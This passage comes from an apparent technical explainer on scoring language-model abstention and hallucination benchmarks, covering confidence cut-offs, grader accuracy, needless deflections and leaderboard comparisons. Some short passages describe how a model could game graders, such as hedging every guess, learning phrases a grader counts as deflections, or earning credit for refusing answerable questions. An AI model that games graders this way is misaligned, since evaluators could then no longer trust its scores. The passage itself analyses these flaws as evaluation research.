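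*I-CALM* reports that its prompt improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at equal coverage. That figure averages a gain of 78% for Llama, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, for which the plain cut-off was better. Most of the average gain therefore comes from Llama, a small, old model.

All three parts of the prompt seem to help GPT-5 mini. J was 0.44 with the full prompt, 0.38 without the principles, 0.33 without the payoffs and 0.30 without the request for a confidence. The researchers also compared the full prompt with versions that lacked the principles, using five models and three question sets. The full prompt had the highest J in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where adding the principles raised the share of errors withheld from 35% to 45% but also raised the share of right answers withheld from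 17% to 33%.

The size of the payoffs mattered much less than it should have, as in other tests of stated penalties. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 60% to 90%, but GPT-5 mini answered 59% of the questions at the lower reward and 61% at the higher one.

A high J also doesn't mean a model's answers can be trusted. With the I-CALM prompt, Llama had the highest J of the three models on PopQA, but more than half of its answers were wrong. It again had the highest J on SimpleQA Verified, 0.273, but 91% of its answers were wrong.

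### Comparing systems at equal coverage

If a system attaches a confidence to each answer, researchers can examine every level of caution. They withhold answers starting with the least confident and plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows risk against coverage. Risk is the share of the remaining answers that are wrong, i/(c + i).

Suppose the model in the worked example moves from A to B to C by withholding its least confident answers. The curve starts at A, with 100% coverage and 50% error. B is at 65% coverage with an error of 20/65, or 31%, and C is at 35% coverage with an error of 5/35, or 14%. Withholding answers at random would give a flat line at 50% error.

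Suppose a rival system answers 35 questions and gets 7 wrong, an error of 20%. It looks better than B, but at the same coverage the first model would have an error of only 14%. A matched-coverage comparison like this requires a confidence score for only one system, because researchers can move that system's cut-off until it answers as many questions as the other.

The area under the curve is the average error over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, but the area depends on how much the model knows as well as how well it ranks its answers, so a model with a smaller area may simply know more. For a model that gets half the questions right, random ranking gives an area of 0.5. Perfect ranking gives 0.15 rather than 0, because once coverage x passes 50% the model has to include wrong answers, and its error is (x − 0.5)/x.

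Developers can also use the curve to choose a cut-off for a target error rate. *I-CALM* describes a cautious method that uses held-out questions to calculate an upper limit on the true error at each of 101 cut-offs, then chooses the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the target. The error on new questions then has a 95% probability of staying within the target, if those questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If no cut-off qualifies, the system withholds every answer.

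### Does training to deflect beat a simple cut-off?

A model trained to deflect has a fixed level of caution, so it appears on the plot as a single point. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tests whether such points lie below the curves that a cut-off can produce. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with R-Tuning, with the ternary reward from TruthRL, and with UCPO, which adjusts the ternary reward's incentive to deflect during training. They tested the models on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without giving them documents.

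For the cut-offs, they used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They applied it to the original models and to versions trained only to answer correctly. The table shows the percentage of given answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. Coverage is equal within each row but differs between rows.

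| Training method | Model trained to deflect | Original model with cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| Ternary reward | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A cut-off on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO without any further training of the model itself. The ternary reward did better than that cut-off, either because the trained model chose its deflections better or because it gave better answers. The researchers separate the two with an identity. Let x be coverage, r the original model's error when it answers everything, g the net share of questions that training changed from wrong to right, and d the share of deflected questions that the original model got wrong. Then

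error among answers given = (r − g − (1 − x)d)/x.

The answers themselves did not change in setting B, so g is 0. Of the 35 deflections, 30 replaced errors, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0.35 × 30/35)/0.65, or 31%, as before.

For the ternary reward, d averaged 84.3%. A cut-off on the original model reached 84.6% at the same coverage when it used semantic entropy, a confidence score based on how far ten extra answers to the same question agree in meaning. A cut-off on a cruder score, the average log-probability of the words in the answer, reached only 59.5%. The trained models were therefore no better than a good cut-off at choosing what to withhold. Their advantage came from g, because training corrected about 5 more answers than it spoiled for every 100 answers given.

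This explains why a cut-off works so well on a model trained only for accuracy. Across three settings of the ternary reward, the accuracy-trained model with a cut-off had the lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error was 1.5 points lower on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, the ternary reward was ahead by 0.3 points, which is close to a tie. The comparisons cover only small models and short factual questions.

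However, the cut-off is easier to adjust after training, as with RLCR. Adding a cut-off to a model trained to deflect can only make it more cautious, because the model has given no answer to the questions it already declines.

### Counting only deflections that cost a right answer

Researchers can also use a separate run to find out which questions a model can answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) does this for three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) that answer from retrieved passages. The paper counts a deflection as needless only if the same model answered that question correctly when all five passages supported the answer. AbstentionBench's over-deflection rate, by contrast, includes every answerable question that a model declines.

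Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with irrelevant ones, but the 1,000 questions remained answerable. When the prompt allowed the models to decline, they declined 21.0% of all the questions but only 8.7% of those they had shown they could answer.

In another condition, the right response was to deflect. Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer, and put it among four irrelevant passages. The table shows average percentages for four methods.

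| Method | Answered despite the edited passage | Needless deflections, all passages supporting | Needless deflections, two passages irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of deflection | 58.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Permission to deflect | 41.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Reasoning first about whether the evidence is sufficient | 37.8 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Deflecting if the answer conflicts with a confident answer from memory | 13.3 | 49.8 | 55.7 |

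Models that were allowed to deflect answered at most 1% of the questions when all the passages were irrelevant, but they often failed to detect false passages. Checking each answer against the model's memory caught most of the false passages but also discarded half of the model's correct answers.

The zero in the table is an artefact. Setiawan determined what each model could answer using the prompt that permits deflection, so by definition that prompt causes no needless deflections when all the passages support the answer. But compared with the prompt that doesn't mention deflection, it turned 378 answers into deflections, and 45.8% of those answers had been right. If Setiawan had used the other prompt to determine what each model could answer, the loss of these right answers would have been counted.

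### Problems with forced guesses and confidence scores

A forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given freely. The I-CALM prompt asks for the guess in the same response, straight after "I don't know". A poor guess makes that deflection look justified. When the researchers varied which of the five principles the prompt contained, GPT-5 mini's forced-answer error ranged from 55.0% to 61.4%, although the model's knowledge did not change. The highest error came from the prompt that kept only the instruction not to make assumptions without evidence.

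This effect may partly explain Llama's high J. Llama got about 31% of the PopQA questions right without the I-CALM prompt, but only 27% with it, even counting its guesses. If all the missing right answers were lost in the guesses, its J should be about 0.38 instead of 0.49, which would still beat the confidence cut-off.

A model told from the start that it can still guess after saying "I don't know" might also deflect more often than it would in ordinary use. Asking for the guess in a separate follow-up request would prevent this, but it would add about 820 requests to the original 1,000 for a model that deflects as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on SimpleQA Verified.

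Confidence scores also have drawbacks. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question, and a probe needs graded answers to learn from and access to the model's internal activity. Even token probabilities were unavailable for two of the three models in the main I-CALM comparison. Any model can state a confidence in words, but the numbers may be too similar to rank the answers by. GPT-4o mini stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for most of the answers it gave, including many wrong ones.

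Forced guesses are informative only when a question has a right answer that the model might give. If the question rests on a false premise, every guess that accepts the premise is wrong, so the second stage can't show whether the model declined because it detected the false premise or because it declines most questions.

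## How graders decide that a response is a deflection

All the scores described so far depend on a grader sorting responses into right, wrong and declined. Most responses are easy to sort, but some mix an admission of ignorance with an answer, and others contain no answer because the system failed. Benchmarks label these cases differently, and graders make mistakes even when the rules are clear.

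### Five borderline responses

Suppose the question asks for the date President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, and the reference answer is 11 April 1951. The table applies the published rules of four benchmarks to five responses. "Probably" marks cases the rules don't mention directly.

| Response | CRAG | SimpleQA | HalluLens | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was 12 June 1951, but I'm not sure" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably a hallucination | Probably a deflection |
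| "April 1951" | Acceptable | Not attempted | Depends on the grader | Not a deflection |
| "Which of his commands do you mean?" | Missing | Not attempted | Probably a hallucination | Deflection |
| Empty output | Missing | Not attempted | Unclear | Unclear |
| "I don't know, but possibly 12 June 1951" | Missing or incorrect | Incorrect | Probably a refusal | Probably a deflection |

The partial answer earns half a point from CRAG's human graders, who treat accurate but incomplete answers as acceptable. It earns nothing on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience would probably label it partly correct, which also earns nothing in the net score.

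HalluLens has no label for a clarifying question. Bang and colleagues first ask the grader whether the model declined because it lacked knowledge, lacked access to information or was uncertain. If the grader answers no, it would probably mark the clarifying question as incorrect or unverifiable, which would count as a hallucination.

The last response fits CRAG's definitions of both "missing" and "incorrect". It could lose credit even if the guess were right, because Yang and colleagues' sample grading prompt tells the grader never to mark a response as accurate if the model says it couldn't answer. "I don't know, but possibly 11 April 1951" would therefore earn nothing. In HalluLens, the grader might never check the guess, because it looks for a refusal first.

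CRAG counts an empty output as missing, which loses no points, but counts an unintelligible or badly formed answer as incorrect, which loses one. A developer could therefore raise the net score by replacing malformed answers with empty ones, and a system that often crashed or timed out would look cautious.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates deflections from wrongly formatted outputs during training. The model writes out its reasoning, judges whether that reasoning is reliable, and then answers. A program searches only the final answer for fixed "I don't know" phrases, while separate rewards deal with formatting. Benchmarks could similarly give invalid outputs their own label. Searching for fixed phrases takes little computation and is consistent, but it probably misses unusual wording such as "The records don't settle this".

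### How often graders are right

Several research teams have compared an automatic grader's labels with human ones, including Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *HALOGEN* has many long responses.

| Benchmark | Grader | Judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Llama 3 70B | Missing or not | 100% |
| CRAG | Llama 3 70B | Right or wrong | 98.6% |
| CRAG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Missing or not | 100% |
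| CRAG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Right or wrong | 94.1% |
| HalluLens | Llama 3.1 70B | Refusal or not | 96.67% |
| HalluLens | Llama 3.1 70B | Right or wrong | 95.56% |
| HALOGEN, impossible historical meetings | Llama 2 70B | Refusal or not | 83% |

CRAG's perfect scores for deflections are probably due largely to its prompts, which tell systems to answer in as few words as possible and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. HALOGEN's grader had a harder task. Models were asked to describe a meeting that never happened, and the grader had to decide from their free-form replies whether they had treated the meeting as real. Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand.

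The HalluLens check may have been about as small, since its two percentages match 87 and 86 out of 90. With that sample size, the grader's true accuracy on refusals could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The grader was also one of the 13 models tested. Yang and colleagues used two graders on CRAG to limit the risk that a model favours its own answers.

*TIAR* reports that the AbstentionBench grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time when Kirichenko and colleagues tested it. The *TIAR* experiments used this small model both to reward responses during training and to score the results, so some of the measured improvement could come from the trained model learning phrases that the grader classifies as deflections.

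Raw accuracy can also look high by chance. GPT-4o refused only 4.13% of the short questions in HalluLens, so a grader that never recognised a refusal would still have been about 96% accurate on its responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that never recognised a refusal would get 0.

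Two people labeled each response from the commercial products on CRAG. They agreed 94% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements. Averaged across the five products, about 58% of responses were labeled perfect, 11% acceptable, 20% incorrect and 11% missing. If both graders used the labels in these proportions, chance agreement would be 40% and kappa would be (0.94 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.90.

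Low deflection rates are especially sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a grader mislabels 3.3% of refusals and 3.3% of answers. A model that refuses 4% of questions would appear to refuse about 7%, and almost half of its recorded refusals would be answers. A model that refuses half of the questions would still appear to refuse half, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

### How label errors change the scores

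The effect of a mistake depends on which two labels the grader confuses. In setting B of the worked example, the model gives 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones and deflects 35 questions. The table shows what happens if a grader mislabels four responses.

| Grading mistake in setting B | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 69% | 25% | 36% |
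| 4 wrong answers labeled as deflections | 45% | 74% | 29% | 29% |
| 4 deflections labeled as wrong answers | 45% | 65% | 21% | 44% |
| 4 right answers labeled as deflections | 41% | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 4 right answers labeled as wrong | 41% | 63% | 17% | 41% |

Confusing wrong answers with deflections doesn't affect accuracy, but it changes every measure that separates the two. The hallucination rate improves in the fourth row even though the grader mistook four right answers for deflections, because deflections add to the rate's denominator.

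A larger penalty magnifies the error. With a penalty of 9, mistaking four wrong answers for deflections raises setting B's score by 36 points, from −135 to −99. A benchmark with large penalties therefore needs a more reliable grader than a benchmark that reports accuracy does.

CRAG's two automatic graders illustrate the fourth kind of mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 92.2% of right answers and 97.8% of wrong ones, while Llama 3 recognised 99.3% and 97.2%. At these rates, the same responses from setting B would have a net score of about 19% when graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% when graded by Llama 3. Averaging the two graders' results halves this error.

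Consistent mistakes can also change which behaviour pays. Suppose that a grader labels a hedged wrong answer as a deflection with probability h, but still gives full credit for a hedged right answer. With a penalty of p and a probability q of being right, a hedged answer earns q − p(1 − q)(1 − h) points on average. Answering therefore pays when

q > p(1 − h) / (1 + p(1 − h)).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% if the grader never makes this mistake, 44% if h is 0.2 and 33% if h is 0.5. If the grader excused every hedged error, a model could add "I'm not sure" to every guess and never lose a point. SimpleQA's rule that a hedged wrong answer is still wrong prevents this if the grader follows it.

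### Credit for refusing an answerable question

A scorer can also label a refusal correctly and then give it undeserved credit. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports this fault in a scorer for LoCoMo, a memory test with 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. Of these, 1,540 are answerable and 446 are adversarial questions that the system should refuse.

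The scorer uses a word-overlap F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. It can also give credit for a refusal if the passages that the memory system retrieved don't contain the exact text of the reference answer. This makes sense for adversarial questions. But if the reference answer to an ordinary question is "three weeks" and the retrieved passage contains "21 days", a model could earn credit for refusing even though it had the evidence.

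The rule also gives the model credit for refusing when the memory system fails to find the relevant conversation, because the reference text is then missing from the passages. Joshi found this fault in the software used to test Eywa, which imitates the official scorer, so the fault may not affect other LoCoMo results.

Joshi's remedy is refusal-aware F1, which scores a refusal as 0 and any other response by ordinary word-overlap F1. The formula as printed would also give 0 to a proper refusal of an adversarial question, but Joshi's explanation limits the rule to answerable questions. Joshi uses the measure for diagnosis, and a language model grader produces the main LoCoMo results.

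Refusal-aware F1 stops a system from earning points by declining answerable questions, but, like accuracy, it rewards guessing. If the memory system fails to retrieve the evidence, a guess that shares one word with the reference answer scores higher than declining to answer. Joshi also recommends tracking refusal rates separately, which would show whether a higher score came with fewer refusals.

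### Long answers

A single label doesn't suit a long response, because a model can decline to answer on one point and make claims about others. For example, a model writing a biography might decline to give the subject's date of birth and then invent a university degree. HALOGEN addresses part of this problem by splitting each response into separate claims and checking each one.

The benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. In six of them, such as writing biographies and summaries, the model should respond. In the other three it should decline, for example when asked to describe a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. Ravichander and colleagues report three measures:

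- The response ratio is the share of prompts to which the model responds.
- The hallucination score is the share of claims in a response that the checker finds unsupported, averaged over the responses given.
- The utility score depends on the task. Where the model should respond, it is the share of supported claims, or 0 for a refusal. Where the model should decline, it is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any response.

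On tasks that call for a response, utility equals the response ratio multiplied by one minus the hallucination score. The table shows results for biographies from older models. The last column is calculated from the others by subtracting the share of unsupported claims, just as CRAG subtracts wrong answers.

| Model | Response ratio | Hallucination score | Utility | Utility with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
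| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Llama 2 70B had a lower hallucination score than the 13B model but also lower utility, because it declined about a third of the biographies. Declining a task that calls for a response never raises utility, since even a mostly false biography scores above 0. With a penalty of 1, Llama 2 70B scores higher than the 13B model, and GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5.

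The hallucination score can be misleading when read without the response ratio. Every response to the impossible-meeting prompts counts as entirely hallucinated, so all 14 models score 1.0. GPT-4 has this score even though it declined nearly all of these prompts, as reflected in its response ratio of 0.00 and utility of 1.00.

The decision to decline still applies to the response as a whole. In one task, the prompt asks for more items than exist. A model could helpfully list the real ones and explain that there are no others, but because the checker looks for listed items, it would probably treat this as a failure to decline, with a utility of 0.

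Leaving a doubtful claim out of a response has the same effect as declining it. If s of a response's m claims are supported, adding another raises the expected share of supported claims only when its chance of being supported exceeds s/m. A model with support for 20 of its 25 claims should therefore add only those it is more than 80% sure of. It could score higher still by making a single safe claim, and Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't check whether a response is complete.

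LongWiki, the part of HalluLens that tests long answers, also measures completeness. Bang and colleagues calculate precision, the share of claims that have support, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by 32. For a response with s supported claims out of m, the harmonic mean of the two is 2s/(m + 32), as long as s is at most 32. As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim raises this score when the claim's chance of being right exceeds half the current score. The response with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 40/57, or 0.70, so the threshold is 35%, compared with 80% under precision alone.

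Models that differ in caution can also get nearly the same score on this average. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 58.54 and 58.50 on LongWiki, but Haiku had higher precision (65% against 57%) and Sonnet had higher recall (65% against 59%). LongWiki reports refusals separately, but only when the model declines the whole question, so a model that says in a biography that it doesn't know a fact gets the same score as one that leaves the fact out without saying so.

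## Comparing model generations

A new model can give far fewer wrong answers than an older one and still have slightly lower accuracy. In OpenAI's September 2025 summary of "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The results come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. OpenAI published the first three rows below, and the rest are calculated from them.

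| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Deflected | 1% | 52% |
| Attempted accuracy | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

From o4-mini to the newer model, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell by 49. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank o4-mini first. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses points, o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty is below 2/49, or about 0.04 points. The newer model leads when the penalty is between 0.04 and 0.85, and above 0.85 a system that declines every question outscores both.

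The newer model's lower accuracy doesn't show that it can answer fewer questions correctly. If o4-mini had guessed on the 1% of questions it declined, its accuracy would have been at most 25%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52%, accuracy would have been between 22% and 74%. It would have reached 25% by getting only about 6% of the declined questions right. The newer model can therefore probably answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but only the withheld answers could confirm this.

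### When the hallucination rate rises with knowledge

The hallucination rate improved in OpenAI's comparison because the newer model mostly replaced wrong answers with deflections. When a newer model simply knows more, the rate can get worse even though users see fewer errors. Suppose that two generations of a model answer the same 100 questions:

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
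| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Deflected | 30 | 8 |
| Attempted accuracy | 57% | 87% |
| Net score | 10 | 68 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/60 = 50% | 12/20 = 60% |

The newer model gives 12 wrong answers and the older one gives 30, but anyone who saw only the last row would think hallucination had become more common.

The two rates also cover different questions. The older model's rate covers 60 failures and the newer model's covers 20, which are probably the hardest of the 100. A fairer test of caution would use only the questions that neither model got right. Suppose the older model also failed all 20 questions that the newer model failed, and gave wrong answers to 14 of them. Its rate on those questions would be 70%, compared with 60% for the newer model, so the newer model would be more cautious. Evaluators can make this comparison only if they keep each model's result on every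 question.

Caution may also get harder as a model's knowledge grows. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. The AA-Omniscience standings of September 2026 fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its net score of 43 implies a hallucination rate of about 73%.

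A model's hallucination rate can rise both because it gives more wrong answers and because it has fewer failures to divide them by. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, and that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. If Opus 5 got about 60% of the questions right, which is close to its figure in the August standings, it got about 20% wrong, against 17% for Opus 4.8. If the wrong answers had stayed at 17%, the rate would still have risen from 36% to 42% because there were fewer failures. So about 6 of the 14 points come from the smaller denominator and about 8 from extra wrong answers. The net score still rose by roughly 4 points. The split barely changes if the true accuracy was a few points lower.

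A change in the hallucination rate also indicates little about its level. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in April that GPT-5.5 had gained 14 points of net score over GPT-5.4, mostly from knowledge and partly from a modest improvement in hallucination. In the April standings from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it got about 37% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. That is far higher than the 50% reported for Opus 5, although GPT-5.5 would seem the more cautious of the two upgrades from the changes alone.

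### New questions and new graders on AA-Omniscience

The questions stayed the same in these examples, but in October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its 6,000-question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Its list of changes doesn't mention the prompt, so the instruction about admitting ignorance is presumably the same. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

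Removing easy questions lowers net scores even if the models don't change. For example, if the publisher removes 30 questions that both models in the previous example got right, both net scores fall.

| Measure | Older, 100 questions | Older, 70 questions | Newer, 100 questions | Newer, 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 14% | 80% | 71% |
| Net score | 10 | −29 | 68 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

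Both net scores fall. The gap between them widens from 58 points to 83 because the same difference in right and wrong answers is divided by 70 instead of 100. The hallucination rate stays the same because both models answered every removed question correctly.

Most models scored lower on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis explains that "this reflects the dataset change, not model regression". It publishes a chart of net scores on both versions, which is the right way to handle such a change because readers can see how far each model's score moved.

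Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception. Its net score rose from 43 to 46 and its accuracy from 67% to 68%. Removing saturated questions can't have caused this, so the new or corrected questions must have suited it better than the old ones. GPT-6 Astra led version 1 in September with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 is third and Astra isn't in the top three, so if Artificial Analysis reran Astra, it scored at most 46 and no longer leads Fable 5.1. Changing the questions can therefore change the order of close competitors as well as their scores.

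The grader had already changed twice while the questions stayed the same. The table shows the best net score at each of five dates and the grader used.

| Date | Version | Grader | Leader | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| 24 April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| 18 August 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5 | 43 |
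| 5 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) made its first change of grader because the original had been deprecated. In August, it chose GPT-5.6 Luna because the model agreed well with human judgement, and it updated all its published results. It described the effect as small, with most models moving by less than a point on the Intelligence Index.

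That reassurance is limited, because the hallucination rate had a weight of only 4% in the index at the time, so a 12-point change in the rate would have moved the index by about half a point. Opus 5's rate may have changed by that much. It was 50% in the July announcement, but the August standings from Jackson and colleagues give the model an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. Those figures imply that it got 24% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 62%, or at least 58% allowing for rounding. The new grader is the most likely explanation, although the July figure could come from a different setting of the model.

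Subtracting the launch record of 4.8 from the current 54 is therefore not a valid measure of progress, because no model improved by 49 points on any one set of questions. On version 1 alone, the best score rose from 4.8 to 44 in about ten months, and even that comparison involves three graders. The rise from 44 to 54 reflects both a different model and different questions. A net score of zero still means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but it is harder for most models to reach on version 1.1.

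To compare the two models' results on the same scale, an evaluator would need Claude 4.1 Opus's score on version 1.1. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the evaluator can use the current grader to regrade its stored responses to the questions that are the same in both versions, and compare the two models on those questions only.

A separate problem is that later models may learn the answers to published questions in training. When version 1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared its public and private parts across 86 models. Net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.991). If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public questions have probably leaked into their training data. VLM-DeflectionBench's plan for fixed, numbered versions addresses the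 same risk.

### The standings in November 2026

On 1 November 2026 the three highest net scores on version 1.1 were 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis also gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%.

Readers can recover approximate counts from these figures. Fable 5.1, with 68% right, got about 22% wrong. For Carbon, let N be the net score and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions. Then

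accuracy = (N + H)/(1 + H) = (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%,

and the wrong-answer share is about 5%. The remaining 37% are deflections and partly correct answers, which these formulas can't separate.

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 9 more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.54 per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%. Fable 5.1 leads only when the penalty is lower.

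A model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. On version 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" reasoning setting and 43 at "xhigh", while Opus 5 scored 37 at its maximum setting and 35 one step below. In August, the label for Claude Fable 5 included "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that the older model answered some questions in its place. These differences of one or two points between settings are as large as some gaps between rival models.

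### Sampling error

Even with the same questions, prompt and grader, a small difference between two scores may be due to the choice of questions. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the net score. If a benchmark has n questions and a net score of N as a fraction, the 95% interval is approximately

±1.96 × √[((c + i)/n − N²)/n].

For 3,000 questions with 50% right and 20% wrong, N is 0.30 and the expression in the inner brackets is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61, so the interval is ±2.8 points. This is wider than the ±2.0 that the original 6,000 questions would give, but the smaller set's harder questions may separate the models better. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, the same rates would give ±4.8.

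The ten repeat runs by Jackson and colleagues show that randomness in the responses had little effect, but they don't measure sampling error, which is the variation between different sets of questions on the same topics. Each run used the same questions, so a model that happens to know an unusually large number of them will score too high in all ten runs. Sampling error matters to anyone who takes the score as a sign of what the model knows in general.

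In the November standings, Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is well outside the margin of about ±3.6 for the difference between their scores. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points, which is within the margin of roughly ±4. These margins are too wide because they treat each score as if it came from a separate set of questions. All three models answered the same 3,000 questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others.

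A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's points from the other's on each question and finding the interval for the average difference. In the worked example, setting B differs from A on 35 of the 100 questions. It gains a point on 30 of them by withholding a wrong answer and loses a point on 5 by withholding a right one, so it leads by 25 points on the net score. The paired calculation gives a margin of ±10.5 points. If A and B had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the margin would be ±24.7 points and the lead would barely be distinguishable from zero.

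Pairing helps more when the two models' results are more similar. If their points have the same variance and a correlation of r, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, the ±4 margin for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 would fall to just under ±2, which would make a 2-point lead borderline. Readers can't calculate this from the published totals because it requires the results for each question.

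The hallucination rate becomes less precise as models improve, because fewer questions count towards it. A model with 80% accuracy on 3,000 questions has 600 failures, so a hallucination rate of 60% has a margin of error of ±3.9 points. At 95% accuracy there are only 150 failures, and the margin is ±7.8 points. A difference of several points between two very accurate models could easily be chance.

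These intervals also assume the questions are independent. If many share a source or a narrow subject, as with the 119 questions on Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA, the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also don't include mistakes by the grader, which affect every question in the same direction and don't shrink as the set grows.

### What a comparison should report

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is informative because it gives all three rates and includes an earlier model. Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate leaderboards and model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. However, their summary of the comparison doesn't give the prompt or the grader, and both can change the result. For example, Epoch AI's guessing-game instruction almost eliminated deflections on SimpleQA Verified.

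To let readers compare an older model with a newer one, an evaluator should therefore publish:

- the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and deflected responses for each model
- the exact prompt, including any stated penalty, and the model's settings
- the version of the question set and the number of questions
- the grader and its version
- results for older models on the same version, with the same prompt and grader
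- scores at several penalties
- forced-answer accuracy, from guesses on the questions that the model declined
- intervals for the scores, and for the differences between models on the same questions.

The table shows as much of this as the published figures allow for OpenAI's pair and for two leading models on AA-Omniscience version 1.1. The shares and scores for the second pair are approximate. The two pairs were scored on different tests, so comparing one pair with the other would be meaningless.

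| Item | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | AA-Omniscience 1.1 |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Right | 24% | 22% | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% | 22% | 5% |
| Deflected or partly right | 1% | 52% | 10% | 37% |
| Score, penalty of ¼ | 5 | 16 | 63 | 57 |
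| Score, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 | 46 | 54 |
| Score, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 | 2 | 45 |
| Possible forced-answer accuracy | 24–25% | 22–74% | 68–78% | 59–95% |
| 95% interval, penalty of 1 | ±2.5 | ±2.1 | ±3.0 | ±2.1 |

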